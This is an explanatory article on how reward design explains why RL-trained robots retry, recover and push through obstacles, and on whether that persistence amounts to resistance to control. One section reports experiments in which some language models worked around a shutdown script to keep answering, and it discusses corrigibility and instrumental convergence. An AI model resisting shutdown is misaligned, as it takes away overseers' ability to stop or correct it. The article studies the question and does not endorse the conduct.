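# Why trained robots keep going when blocked: reward design and the question of resistance to control

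## How robots are trained by reward, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An engineer writes a formula that scores the machine's behaviour from moment to moment, the machine tries many actions, often in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts its controller so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Roboticists use the method for walking, grasping and navigating cluttered rooms. Robots trained this way often keep going when something blocks them. They may try again, get up after a fall, shove a chair aside or strain against a hand that holds them. People disagree about how to interpret this persistence.

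For example, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a four-legged robot called ANYmal, described in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. The controller uses joint sensors and a motion sensor in the body, but no cameras. When a front foot caught on the edge of a step 16.8 centimetres high, the robot raised that foot well above its usual height on the next stride, cleared the edge and walked on. Lee and colleagues write that such reflexes were "not specified in any way during training".

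On one reading, the robot did what it had been rewarded for doing. It earned points for progress in the commanded direction, and a stuck foot prevented progress, so training favoured movements that freed the foot. On another reading, the robot shows the beginnings of a drive to overcome whatever restrains it, which might one day include people. A serious literature supports this worry, though much of it concerns software agents built on language models. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, cites experiments with such models in calling the concern that a capable agent may resist interruption "no longer speculative". The dispute is over whether a robot that frees its own foot belongs in the same category as an agent that resists interruption.

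### Policy, reward and return

Training adjusts the policy, the function that turns a robot's sensor readings and commands into motor actions. In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to give way when someone pulls on it. Their walking policy takes a command, such as to move forward at half a metre per second, and recent readings from the robot's own body. It outputs target positions for the robot's 29 joints fifty times a second.

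The reward function is the formula that scores each of those moments. For an arm that sorts parts it could be as simple as one point for every part in the right bin. The algorithm aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole attempt, and later rewards usually count for less. If R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. Li and colleagues use 0.99. A point that their humanoid will earn two seconds from now, a hundred steps ahead, therefore counts as about 0.37 of a point today. Discounting builds in a preference for haste, since the same success is worth more if it comes sooner.

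Each attempt at a task is called an episode, and a termination rule sets when it ends. In *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)*, Xia, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to cross furnished rooms. An episode ended when the robot came within its own body width of the goal or after 1,000 steps, which corresponds to 100 seconds. In walking tasks, a fall commonly ends the episode too, and the robot then earns no more reward.

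### What engineers pay for

The simplest reward is a sparse one, which the robot receives only when the task succeeds. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard. The arm got a positive reward when a separate image classifier labeled the task complete, and zero otherwise.

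Sparse rewards are hard to learn from, because a robot that moves at random may never succeed and so never receive a signal. Engineers often add intermediate rewards to guide it, which they call reward shaping. Xia and colleagues gave the robot 10 points for reaching its goal, plus a reward at each step in proportion to how much closer it had moved. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing rewards by trial and error, shaping can speed up learning but may pull behaviour away from what the designer meant, while rewarding only success matches the goal but may give too little signal to train on. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) reports that many recent robot-learning projects rely on sparse rewards alone, while others put much effort into denser ones.

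Walking robots and humanoids mostly learn from a tracking reward, which is higher the closer the robot stays to a commanded speed or a reference motion. In the walking task of Li and colleagues, the main reward term is highest when the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and it falls as the error grows. Errors that a person causes also count, so dragging the robot sideways lowers the score just as a stumble would.

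A contact cost is any penalty for touching, hitting or pressing on things. Xia and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each step in which their robot touched a movable object. Other designs score contact with people. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) describes a humanoid that is rewarded for keeping contact forces within a comfortable band and penalised for force at body parts that should not be touching the person.

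Finally, engineers apply random pushes, pulls or changes during training so that the policy learns to cope with them, a method called disturbance randomization. Lee and colleagues pushed the simulated ANYmal, varied the friction under its feet and added noise to its sensor readings.

### Why a stalled robot earns less

ANYmal's reward includes a term for speed. Let v be the robot's speed in the commanded direction, in metres per second. The speed term equals exp(−2(v − 0.6)²) when v is below 0.6, and 1 otherwise. A stuck robot, with v at zero, scores exp(−0.72), or about 0.49, so at each step it gets almost half the available points and misses the rest. Lee and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.05, used a discount factor of 0.995 and capped episodes at 400 steps. With those settings, the discounted total from the speed term over a full episode is about 4.2 for a robot that stays stuck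 throughout, and about 8.7 for one that always walks at 0.6 metres per second or faster.

The same formula also penalises struggling. Going from standstill to full speed adds about 0.026 to the reward per step. An extra 100 newton-metres of torque, summed over the joints, subtracts only 0.002. Scraping the ground with a body part other than a foot subtracts 0.02 per contact. Pitching the trunk at one radian per second subtracts about 0.03, more than the speed term could add in the same step. A short struggle that frees the robot for the rest of the episode therefore increases total reward, while an endless, violent one that fails to free it reduces the total.

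With a sparse reward, an arm that gives up earns zero. Any further attempt with some chance of success has a positive expected return, unless attempts carry a penalty. Discounting also favours trying at once. Luo and colleagues point out that maximising the return in their set-up amounts to maximising the probability of success.

Penalties for contact can change which behavior earns the most reward. At the highest penalty that Xia and colleagues tried, one point per step, pushing against a chair for ten steps (one second) cancels the 10-point bonus for arriving. A detour, or even giving up, may then score better than continuing to push.

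The rule that stalling earns less reward has exceptions. Li and colleagues give a small reward at every step for not having triggered termination, and a robot receives it whether it advances or not. A badly chosen reward can cause a bigger problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the standard walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Two hand-written policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much as trained policies that had scored well. So the rule holds where the reward depends on progress, and one has to read the formula to know whether it does.

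The incentive produces the behaviour only if the robot meets the blockage, or something close enough to it, in training and happens to find a way out at least now and then, so that the algorithm can reinforce it. The reward shaped ANYmal's behaviour indirectly. It trained a "teacher" policy that had full knowledge of the simulated terrain, and the network on the real robot learned to imitate that teacher using only body sensors.

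### Retrying, recovery and pushing through

Persistence means continuing, retrying or rerouting towards a task after a block or disturbance, with no motive implied. It covers three behaviours that look alike on video but have different causes.

Retrying means trying again after a failed attempt, as when a gripper closes on empty air, opens, and reaches for the object again, perhaps from another side. A policy can do this without a plan or memory of failure. If it maps "object on the table, gripper open" to "reach", it will reach whenever that situation comes up.

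Recovery means returning to a condition from which the robot can continue its task. A humanoid recovers when it regains its commanded speed after someone lets go of its wrist. Other examples are a robot getting back on its feet and ANYmal freeing its trapped foot.

A robot pushes through an obstacle by keeping up force until the obstacle gives way. Lee and colleagues saw this in thick vegetation. They trained a second network to decode the controller's internal signals, and it showed an estimated force opposing the direction of travel, which the controller countered by pressing forward. One setting can determine whether a robot pushes at all. In *Perceptive Pedipulation with Local Obstacle Avoidance* (2024), ANYmal reaches for targets with a foot, and its command includes a contact switch. When a target was inside an obstacle, the simulated robot avoided the obstacle and missed the target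 with the switch at 0, but moved its foot to the target and tipped the obstacle over with the switch at 1.

### What would count as resistance to control

An interruption occurs when a person or a safety system stops the robot or overrides its actions. Resistance to control means acting to prevent or undo an interruption specifically because it is an interruption. A robot that presses equally hard against a shrub and its operator's hand makes the operator's job harder, but it does not resist control in this sense.

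The definition is close to those that philosophers use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews several. Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if, among other things, it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with any request to shut down. An agent can fail these standards by ignoring a stop command or by acting beforehand to prevent one.

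The expectation that capable agents might do either rests on an argument from instrumental convergence. It holds that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so agents with almost any goal are likely to protect their own operation, including by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for human preferences, so no conclusion follows until one knows what the goals are and how they weigh against each other. The argument is hard to apply to a walking controller. Lee and colleagues say of theirs that "if the machine is commanded to walk off a cliff, it will". The controller has no cameras, so this proves little about robots that can see, but its training included self-protection only in the form of keeping balance and sparing the hardware.

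Experiments with language models have tested directly for resistance to shutdown. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models managed to keep answering in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut that to 0 and 2 percent in two of them and to 72 percent in the third. A team at Google DeepMind later removed the behaviour entirely in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Unlike a blind walking controller, the models in these experiments were given a description of the shutdown and could act on it.

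The distinction determines what a robot's behaviour is evidence of, but not whether the robot is safe. In the reward-design comparison, a simulated assistive robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on its task reward. It was not resisting anyone, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Four questions for every case

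Four questions help to decide which reading fits a given robot:

1. What did the reward pay for?
2. What disturbances did training contain?
3. What happens when only the reward changes?
4. Does the robot treat a person or a stop command differently from an obstacle?

A trained robot's behaviour is often less surprising once we know what it was rewarded for and what it met in training. Nobody specified ANYmal's foot-freeing reflex, but the robot received a small reward for swinging each foot higher than the ground around it, and its simulated terrain included fields of square blocks up to 30 centimetres high that caught its feet.

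Changing only the reward comes closest to a controlled experiment. Li and colleagues trained one version of their motion-tracking humanoid with its original reward and no added pulls. In simulation, it gave way by an average of 9.96 centimetres to steady pulls of 5 and 10 newtons. A second version, trained with the same reward but pulled throughout training, learned to hold its position better and gave way by only 6.80 centimetres. A third was trained with the same kinds of pulls, but its reward favoured low interaction force and gave tracking errors less weight during a pull. It gave way by 18.75 centimetres. This comparison shows that the reward governs the behaviour, but not whether the stiffer robot had a drive to resist. If training could instil such a drive, a new reward might also remove it.

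That is why the question about people and stop commands matters most for the dispute. The humanoid of Li and colleagues has no explicit measurement of outside forces, only its command and the readings from its own body, so it could not distinguish a hand from a snagged cable pulling equally hard on the same wrist. A stop command, however, is a direct input. Under ANYmal's reward, the speed term drops to zero once the command is to stop, and any movement of the body then lowers the score. The reward therefore favors standing still on command, even though the same controller pushes the robot over a step when the command is to walk. If a person holds the robot back while the walk command stays on, the reward formula does not distinguish that person from any other obstacle.

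A hand-written rule in ANYmal's controller halts the stepping rhythm half a second after a stop command, but restarts it if the body moves faster than 0.3 metres per second, so that the robot can catch its balance. A hard enough shove will therefore make the standing robot start stepping, which a bystander might mistake for disobedience. Evidence of a drive to resist being stopped would have to come from behaviour aimed at preventing the stop, such as pushing harder against a hand reaching for the off switch than against a branch exerting the same force, or moving out of reach before the hand arrives. How engineers record a stop during training affects whether a robot could learn to behave this way.

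Skeptics of the view that a robot persists because it has a drive argue that its persistence reflects a narrow reward, which training has optimised under disturbances much like those the robot later meets. They conclude that this persistence is not evidence of general autonomy or of resistance to control.

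## Legged robots that free a trapped foot or get up after a fall

ANYmal's response to a trapped foot is a good first test of the skeptics' argument, because the robot learned this reflex in training and nobody programmed it. The controller dates from 2020 and newer ones have followed, but Lee and colleagues published the whole reward formula and the range of every simulated terrain, so readers can check what the robot was rewarded for and what it had practised. Robots that stand up after a fall are a harder test, because they look more determined to a bystander and some of them have no stop command among their inputs.

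### Training a robot to walk without seeing

Lee and colleagues trained two networks, first a teacher and then a student. The teacher received information that no real robot can measure: the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any push the simulator was applying. They trained it with reinforcement learning to collect reward. The student received only the last two seconds of readings from the robot's own body. During its training, the student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher computed the action it would have taken in the same situation, and the algorithm reduced the difference between their actions. The student also had to reproduce the teacher's internal summary of the terrain. The student, which was the network used on the real robot, never received a reward of its own.

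The simulated ground included hills (some of them slippery), fields of square steps, and staircases. An automatic curriculum set their difficulty. Each moment counted as a success if the robot was moving in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second, about a third of its top speed. The curriculum favoured terrains where the robot succeeded between 50 and 90 percent of the time.

Because this rule counted a stalled robot as failing, the curriculum mostly supplied ground where ANYmal sometimes got stuck but usually got through, rather than ground where it was stuck most of the time. ANYmal therefore had little practice with a blockage that never gives way, such as a person with a firm grip.

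### What a stalled robot loses, and what a stop command changes

The reward has seven terms. Four reward speed in the commanded direction, turning when told to turn, keeping the body steady, and lifting each swinging foot above the ground around it. The other three penalize body parts hitting the terrain, jerky foot movements, and torque. A stalled robot loses about 0.026 per time step from the speed term alone. If one of the two feet swinging in a trot is caught below the edge of a step, the robot loses another 0.005 from the foot-clearance term, for a total of about 0.031.

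The speed term rises most steeply at about 0.1 metres per second. The first gain in speed after a stall therefore earns more reward than the same gain at higher speeds, and going from standstill to 0.2 metres per second recovers nearly half of the reward lost to the stall.

The penalty for lifting the foot is small by comparison. If a higher swing takes an extra 100 newton-metres of torque, the penalty is 0.002 per step, about a thirteenth of the lost speed reward. Even if a successful lift restored full speed only for as long as the lift took, lifting would be worth the penalty if one attempt in thirteen worked. This rough estimate leaves out the risk of a fall and the small penalty for jerky movement, but the margin is wide. In practice, a freed robot walks on for much longer than one swing.

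Lee and colleagues trained this controller to stop as well as to walk. Under a stop command, the speed term drops out and the steadiness term penalises any movement. The robot earns 0.08 per step from the steadiness term if it stands still and about 0.063 if it moves at 0.6 metres per second. Moving therefore loses it 0.017 per step, whereas the same stride gained it 0.026 under a walking command. Lee and colleagues also built their hand-written rule for halting the stepping rhythm into the training environment, so the robot learned with it in place.

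### The foot-trapping reflex

On flat ground the left front foot rose at most 12.9 centimetres and the right front foot 13.6, so an ordinary stride could not clear the 16.8-centimetre step. After a collision the left front foot rose as high as 22.5 centimetres and the right 18.5. Once the front legs were up, the hind feet also rose higher, the left to 16.6 centimetres instead of 13.5 and the right to 15.9 instead of 9.06.

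The robot also reacted when an obstacle hit the middle of its shin. Many older controllers trigger a scripted reflex when a sensor or an estimate indicates contact at the foot, and Lee and colleagues point out that such a reflex would not respond properly to a collision at the shin. Their controller has no separate contact detector and responds to the collision's effect on the joints.

They also measured which past readings influenced the height command for the foot. The collision happened about 2.1 seconds into the recording, and at 3.4 seconds, while the robot was still climbing, the readings from the impact still strongly influenced the command. The network that decodes the controller's internal signals also showed the estimated ground in front of the robot rising after the impact. So, as part of the reflex, the controller keeps a short record of the collision and something like an estimate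 of the step.

Lee and colleagues had chosen the step terrain deliberately so that feet would get caught on it, but they left the response to training.

### The same reward does not always produce the reflex

Not every robot trained with such a reward learns to free its feet. Lee and colleagues trained a student directly by reinforcement learning, with the teacher's reward and settings but no teacher to copy. In simulation it could neither walk on a slope nor climb a step. Teachers that trained on randomly chosen terrain, without the curriculum, did clearly worse on the test terrains. Shortening the memory to a fiftieth of a second also worsened performance, especially when the hind legs reached the step.

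Shah, Tiwari and Bera (2024), in *MTAC*, found that the choice of training terrain alone can determine whether a robot learns to free a trapped foot. They trained a simulated four-legged robot only on stairs, and it learned to lift a trapped foot over the edge, including sideways. When they trained the same model on a general mixture of terrains, the behaviour disappeared because the robot settled on a gait that suited the mixture as a whole. They describe this result but don't measure it, so it is weaker evidence than the tests on ANYmal, where the robot kept the reflex with a mixture of terrains.

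A newer study comes closer to changing only the reward. In *Robust Robot Walker*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a small quadruped, the Unitree A1, to get past thin bars, narrow pits and poles by touch. The reward for being close to a goal was 1/(0.4 + d), where d is the distance in metres. A robot stuck two metres short receives about 0.42 per step, and a robot at the goal receives 2.5. They then trained a version that followed an ordinary velocity command instead.

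Each version was tested with 1,000 simulated robots on a 60-metre runway with all three kinds of trap. Of the robots rewarded for reaching the goal, 93.4 percent arrived. None of those rewarded for velocity did, and they covered 3.4 metres on average. The command changed along with the reward, so the reward alone may not explain the gap. One plausible reason for it is that a robot must step aside to get past a pole, which a velocity reward penalizes but a distance reward hardly does. Zhu and colleagues saw such detours on the real robot, which drew its front legs back after touching a bar and sidestepped around poles. When several of its legs were stuck in a pit, it kicked hard until it climbed out.

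The same robot has a separate reward for standing still once it is within 20 centimetres of its goal. In use, an operator's joystick sets an imaginary goal at a constant distance from the robot, and setting that distance to zero makes the robot stand still. Someone who saw only the kicking, and not this standing behaviour, might well call it a struggle to escape.

### Getting up after a fall

Engineers want robots to get up by themselves so that people don't have to step in after a fall. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, 26 of 46 trials included a fall, and people had to step in after 25 of them. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as part of its case for its training method, HumanUP.

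In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), researchers placed the four-legged robot ANYmal in nine random positions, one of them almost upside down, and switched the controller on. The robot flipped itself upright every time. *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019) followed with a complete system that has separate policies for righting the body, standing up and walking. A fourth network chooses among them 50 times a second.

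The formula for righting the body consists of penalties, the heaviest for being tilted away from upright. Smaller penalties discourage hard impacts, jerky motion, high torque and collisions between legs. An episode ends only when time runs out, so the simulated robot cannot escape the penalty for lying on its side. The researchers ran 100 trials on the real robot, 50 from lying positions and 50 in which they disturbed it while it stood or walked. It fell more than 100 times and failed to recover three times. These failures occurred when a joint had turned through a full circle or more, which had rarely happened in training.

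Two humanoid projects from 2025 used the Unitree G1, which stands 1.32 metres tall. One of them, *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), describes a method called HoST. Its main reward depends on head height and on how upright the body is. The head term is at its maximum from one metre upwards and decreases smoothly below that. By its formula, the robot earns about 0.23 with its head 20 centimetres off the floor and about 0.56 at half a metre. Once the robot is up, it also earns a further group of rewards for staying upright and still.

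HumanUP trains a robot in two stages. The first rewards height, gaining height, being upright and putting weight on the feet, with few restrictions on how the robot moves. The simulated robot learns a way of getting up that takes under a second but is much too violent for real hardware. The second stage slows that motion down eightfold and rewards a new policy for following it smoothly.

| | Lee and colleagues, 2019 | HoST | HumanUP |
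|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | ANYmal, four legs | G1 humanoid | G1 humanoid |
| Start of a training episode | Dropped from 0.5 m, random joint angles | Lying, seated or leaning | Lying, after settling for 10 s |
| Past readings in the input | 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Success on the real robot | Over 97% | 20 of 20 | 78.3% getting up, 98.3% rolling over |

The success rates can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differed. He et al. tested theirs on concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow, where the manufacturer's controller succeeded in 41.7 percent of trials. HoST got its perfect score in five trials on each of four surfaces. In another team's comparison, reported in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), the robot did not stand up consistently on any of the terrains when using HoST, and its legs often crossed on the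 way up. The manufacturer's controller could not cope with varied starting postures, but it did get the robot up in that comparison by replaying a fixed sequence of joint movements, so getting up after a fall evidently doesn't require learning, let alone a drive to do so.

Changing the balance of rewards can eliminate the behaviour. In 2019 Lee and colleagues found that ANYmal learned to stay still if they applied the full penalties for torque and joint movement from the start of training. They had to start those penalties near zero and raise them gradually. Xialin He and colleagues had the same problem with the G1, which never learned to get up when they applied every restriction on movement in a single stage. If the robots had a drive to stand that was independent of the reward, it should have persisted better under heavier penalties on movement.

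The reward alone was not enough for this robot to learn to stand up either. Huang and colleagues normally use a separate network to estimate future reward for each group of reward terms. When they used a single network for all the groups and kept the reward functions the same, their simulated robot never stood up. It also needed an upward pull early in training, which started at 200 newtons and shrank as the robot improved. Without that pull, it failed on every terrain except the platforms, where it started out seated.

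More recent policies combine getting up with walking. *ReLoco* (2026) describes a humanoid that was kicked 47 times while standing. It stayed standing 5 times and fell and got up 34 times. In the other 8 cases, a hardware protection against impact ended the trial. In 30 timed trials, it took an average of 2.6 seconds to get up. In four further trials, the robot was kicked while walking or running, and each time it fell, got up and resumed the commanded movement. It was following a command that was still active, though onlookers might take this for defiance.

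### A fall, or a person laying the robot down

Suppose a technician lowers a running robot onto its back to change a battery. Can the policy tell that this was no accident?

The three controllers in the table almost certainly cannot tell how the robot ended up on the ground. They receive its tilt, its rate of rotation, the positions and speeds of its joints and their own recent commands, none of which records a cause. The past readings cover at most a fifth of a second, so once the robot has lain still for half a second, they contain practically no trace of how it got there.

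Training also gave the robots no reason to distinguish falling from being lowered by hand. HumanUP's simulated robots dropped from half a metre and then lay for ten seconds before the episode began. HoST's robots also practised rising from a seat and from leaning against a wall, neither of which is a fall. Tests on the real ANYmal are consistent with this. In 50 of them, the robot was already lying on the ground when the researchers started the controller, and it righted itself every time. Nobody in these studies lowered a robot by hand while its controller was running, so the conclusion is inferred from the controllers' inputs and has not been tested directly.

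The robot's current state therefore triggers the behaviour, however the robot got there. In the 2019 system, the selector network picks self-righting whenever the current readings make it the best choice. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) describes a single policy for all three skills. During training, the robot counts as fallen based on the direction of gravity relative to its body, which is the same for a robot on its back whether it fell or someone put it there. Training then scores its movements against recorded examples of getting up instead of examples of walking.

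A policy with a longer memory could in principle distinguish being lowered by a person from falling. ANYmal's walking controller of 2020 kept two seconds of readings, and its internal signals carried information about outside forces. Joint sensors produce different readings during three seconds of careful lowering than during a sudden fall. According to *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026), stand-up controllers typically act only once the robot has settled, but a few newer policies handle the descent as well. A policy that handles the descent would at least have the relevant readings, but it would learn to use them only if its reward depended on the difference, for instance if it got more reward for staying down after a person had lowered it.

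Until then, the instruction to stay down has to come from outside the policy. HoST has no command among its inputs, so the only way to keep that robot on the floor is not to run the policy. The ANYmal system of 2019 receives a velocity command, but its selector is penalized for a low or tilted body whatever the command is. Under that penalty, a robot lying down with a command of zero speed should get up and then stand still. To the technician, it would seem to be refusing to stay down, and people have drawn similar conclusions from videos of several humanoids thrashing on the floor in public. HoST also cannot see its surroundings and sometimes hit them as it rose in outdoor tests, so it could hit a person leaning over it.

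### Stop commands and unfamiliar ground

Skeptics say that these robots persist against terrain but stop when someone tells them to. The reward formulas for the walking controllers support this. ANYmal and the A1 both received more reward for standing still when commanded to, and neither formula offers any reward that a robot could gain by preventing the command. There is less evidence about the behaviour itself. Lee and colleagues tested climbing, slipping, payloads and pushes, but they did not report how quickly the robot stops if the command arrives while it is freeing a foot, a trial that would be easy to run.

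The claim needs rewording for the getting-up policies. HoST doesn't stop on command because it receives no stop command. This isn't resistance to control, since a policy can hardly work against a signal it never receives. But it means that whether such a robot stops on command depends on the software and hardware around the policy, like the impact protection that cut short eight of the ReLoco trials.

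ANYmal's results are hard to square with the skeptics' other claim, that the robots train on disturbances much like those they later meet. The robot learned its reflex for freeing a trapped foot on hard square blocks, in a simulation with rigid ground and no mud, snow or plants, yet the reflex also worked against things that nobody had simulated. On the real robot, the controller averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss, 0.34 in mud and 0.25 in thick vegetation, and it never failed in those forest trials. An older, hand-designed controller was slower on moss and in mud and often failed in the undergrowth. The new controller also drove two robots through four 60-minute missions in an underground contest without a failure.

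Snow and brambles were new as materials, but the simulator had already exposed the robot to slippery ground, caught feet and pushes on the body. A robot without cameras detects an obstacle only through its effect on the joints and trunk, so a bramble is not very different from a push. In training, the teacher had also received data on opposing forces like the one the controller registered in dense vegetation. Performance also fell when conditions went further outside the trained range. The 2019 recovery system was trained on flat ground, and its designers expected it to fail on steep or rough terrain. *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains* (2024) describes a separate training effort for such ground.

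The skeptics can still conclude that the robot has no motive, since it kept walking in the commanded direction through mud and brambles and no one saw it pursue anything else. But situations "much like" those in training must include anything that produces similar readings at the robot's joints, which is a broad class. For people nearby, that breadth matters more than the absence of a motive. ANYmal pushed through brambles that were not in its training set, so it might also push against a hand gripping its leg while the walk command is on, though that was probably not in the training set either.

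## Robot arms that grasp again after a person interferes

Robot arms allow a more direct test of how a trained policy reacts to people, because researchers have knocked objects out of the grippers and forced the grippers open mid-task. In most reported cases, the arm reached for an object again. The rewards are also much simpler than ANYmal's seven-term reward, so one can calculate by hand when another attempt is worth more than giving up.

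### Learning from 580,000 grasps

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of a bin. Each arm had a two-finger gripper and a single colour camera mounted over its shoulder. Newer systems can do far more, but this one has a very short reward formula, and the researchers counted the outcomes when someone moved the object.

The robot receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if its gripper is holding an object above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. It also receives a penalty of 0.05 for each step before the end. The episode ends after 20 steps, or earlier if the robot chooses a "terminate" action. To check for success, the system makes the arm drop anything it has picked up back into the bin and compares camera images from before and after the drop.

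The arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. At first, a script picked a random spot, lowered the gripper, closed it and raised it, which worked 15 to 30 percent of the time. The learned policy took over data collection once it succeeded in half its attempts. A policy trained only on this stored data picked up unfamiliar objects in 87 percent of attempts. A further 28,000 grasps, collected while training continued, raised that to 96 percent. An earlier method by Sergey Levine and colleagues reached 78 percent.

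The policy regrasped when an object began to slip, although nobody had programmed it to do so. It followed a ball that rolled out of the gripper, and it knocked over a ketchup bottle that was easier to pick up lying down.

Kalashnikov and colleagues also tested the policy with a tennis ball, which they pushed out of the way the first time it was between the gripper's fingers. The policy still grasped the ball in 28 of 38 trials, compared with 4 of 25 for the earlier method. The earlier method considered only the next grasp and did not control when the gripper opened and closed, so the reward alone can't account for the difference.

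In another demonstration, someone pushed an object out of the gripper during a grasp, and the robot picked up a different object. This fits its reward, which is the same for any object in the bin. A robot trying to win back what the person had taken would probably have gone after the first object.

### How a success-only reward leads to retrying

The policy chooses its movements with a Q-function, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given action. The network's inputs are the current camera image, whether the gripper is open, the gripper's height and a candidate action. At each step, the software scores 64 candidates, then samples 64 more near the best six, and the robot carries out the best one found.

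Training passes the value of success back to earlier steps. When the robot is holding an object high enough, ending the episode is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step cost of 0.05, being one step away is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.05, or 0.85. Two steps away is worth 0.715, and five steps away about 0.39. These figures assume that success is certain, but the network learns from attempts that sometimes fail, so its estimates are lower.

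If a person pulls the object out of the gripper and drops it back in the bin, the next image shows an empty gripper above a bin with an object in it. Reaching has often led to a reward in this situation, so it gets a high score. The network receives no earlier images, so it has no record that an attempt has just failed or that a person caused the failure.

A visible hand would lower the score only if hands in the training images had tended to appear with failure or a penalty. The reward gave the arms no reason to stop for a hand, and they mostly practised alone. People replaced the objects every four hours during working hours and left the robots unattended at night and on weekends.

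The arms did get practice at losing objects, however. While the learned policy was collecting data, the software replaced 20 percent of its actions with random ones, and 17 percent of those switched the gripper between open and closed. These switches therefore made up 3.4 percent of all steps, and about half of the episodes that ran for the full 20 steps would have contained at least one. A gripper that opens at random during a lift drops its object, much as it would if a person pried the gripper open. This supports the skeptics' claim that robots persist under disturbances like those in their training, even though no person interfered in that way during training.

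The reward would not have been enough without varied practice. In simulation, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained three policies on 300,000 recorded steps each. The first, trained on steps from the script, succeeded in 20 percent of its grasps. The second, trained on steps from a mediocre learned policy, succeeded in 37 percent. The third, trained on an equal mix of the two, succeeded in 86 percent.

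### When giving up is worth more than trying again

If a robot is rewarded only for success, retrying earns more expected reward than giving up unless attempts are penalized. The penalty needed to make giving up the better choice depends on the chance of success.

Suppose an attempt takes n steps and succeeds with probability p. Let γ be the discount factor and c the cost per step. The value of the attempt is

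V = pγⁿ − c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

and the value of giving up is 0. If an attempt takes five steps and γ is 0.9, this becomes roughly V = 0.590p − 4.095c.

If a robot has time for two attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success and a penalty of 0.05 per step, the first attempt alone is worth 0.295 − 0.205, or 0.090. If it fails, the second attempt is also worth 0.090 at that moment, because quitting would not undo the penalties from the first, so the robot should try again. The option of a second attempt raises the value of the whole episode from 0.090 to 0.117.

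Giving up is better than trying again once the penalty per step exceeds 0.144p, where p is the chance of success. For a 50 percent chance, that threshold is 0.072. Above the threshold, the first attempt isn't worth making either, because its odds are the same. It makes sense for a robot to try once and then quit only if the odds got worse after the first attempt, for instance because the object rolled into a corner.

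| Chance that the retry succeeds | Value of the retry at a cost of 0.05 per step | Cost per step above which giving up is better |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.327 | 0.130 |
| 50% | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| 30% | −0.028 | 0.043 |
| 10% | −0.146 | 0.014 |

If a person keeps taking the object away, the chance of success falls towards zero, and a policy that estimated this chance correctly would stop. The real arms were probably worse at stopping than the formula suggests, because the last layer of their Q-function could output only values between 0 and 1. It therefore could not score a hopeless retry below giving up.

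Small objects sometimes got stuck in the corners of the bin, where the limits on the arm's movement often made them impossible to grasp. In one test, the arm failed several times in a row to pick up a small black lock. It repeated the attempt partly because the test procedure gave the robot 30 attempts to empty the bin, regardless of how the previous ones had gone.

The policy also tended to regrasp repeatedly in dense clutter. Kalashnikov and colleagues list this among its failures and describe it as "not as goal-directed" as its behaviour in emptier bins, though someone watching might take it for determination.

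The researchers also varied the reward while keeping the stored data the same. A policy that received only the camera image succeeded in 53 percent of grasps without a penalty for each step and in 63 percent with a penalty of 0.05. Lowering the discount factor to 0.7 instead, which also favours speed, reduced success to 28 percent. The comparison shows that a modest time penalty can improve grasping, but it does not show how the penalty affects persistence because the researchers did not count retries.

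### People force the grippers open

HIL-SERL, the system Luo and colleagues built in 2024, does not directly penalize the robot for taking longer. In its grasping tasks, the robot receives only a reward for completing the task and a small penalty for operating the gripper, which discourages needless opening and closing.

Before training, a person steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These examples are used to train the classifier that determines the reward, which is usually more than 95 percent accurate. The person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. After that the robot practises on its own, and the person can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse, whose commands replace the policy's. The person steps in often at first and eventually not at all. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, though fitting a timing belt over two pulleys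 took six. A later section covers what a robot can learn from these takeovers.

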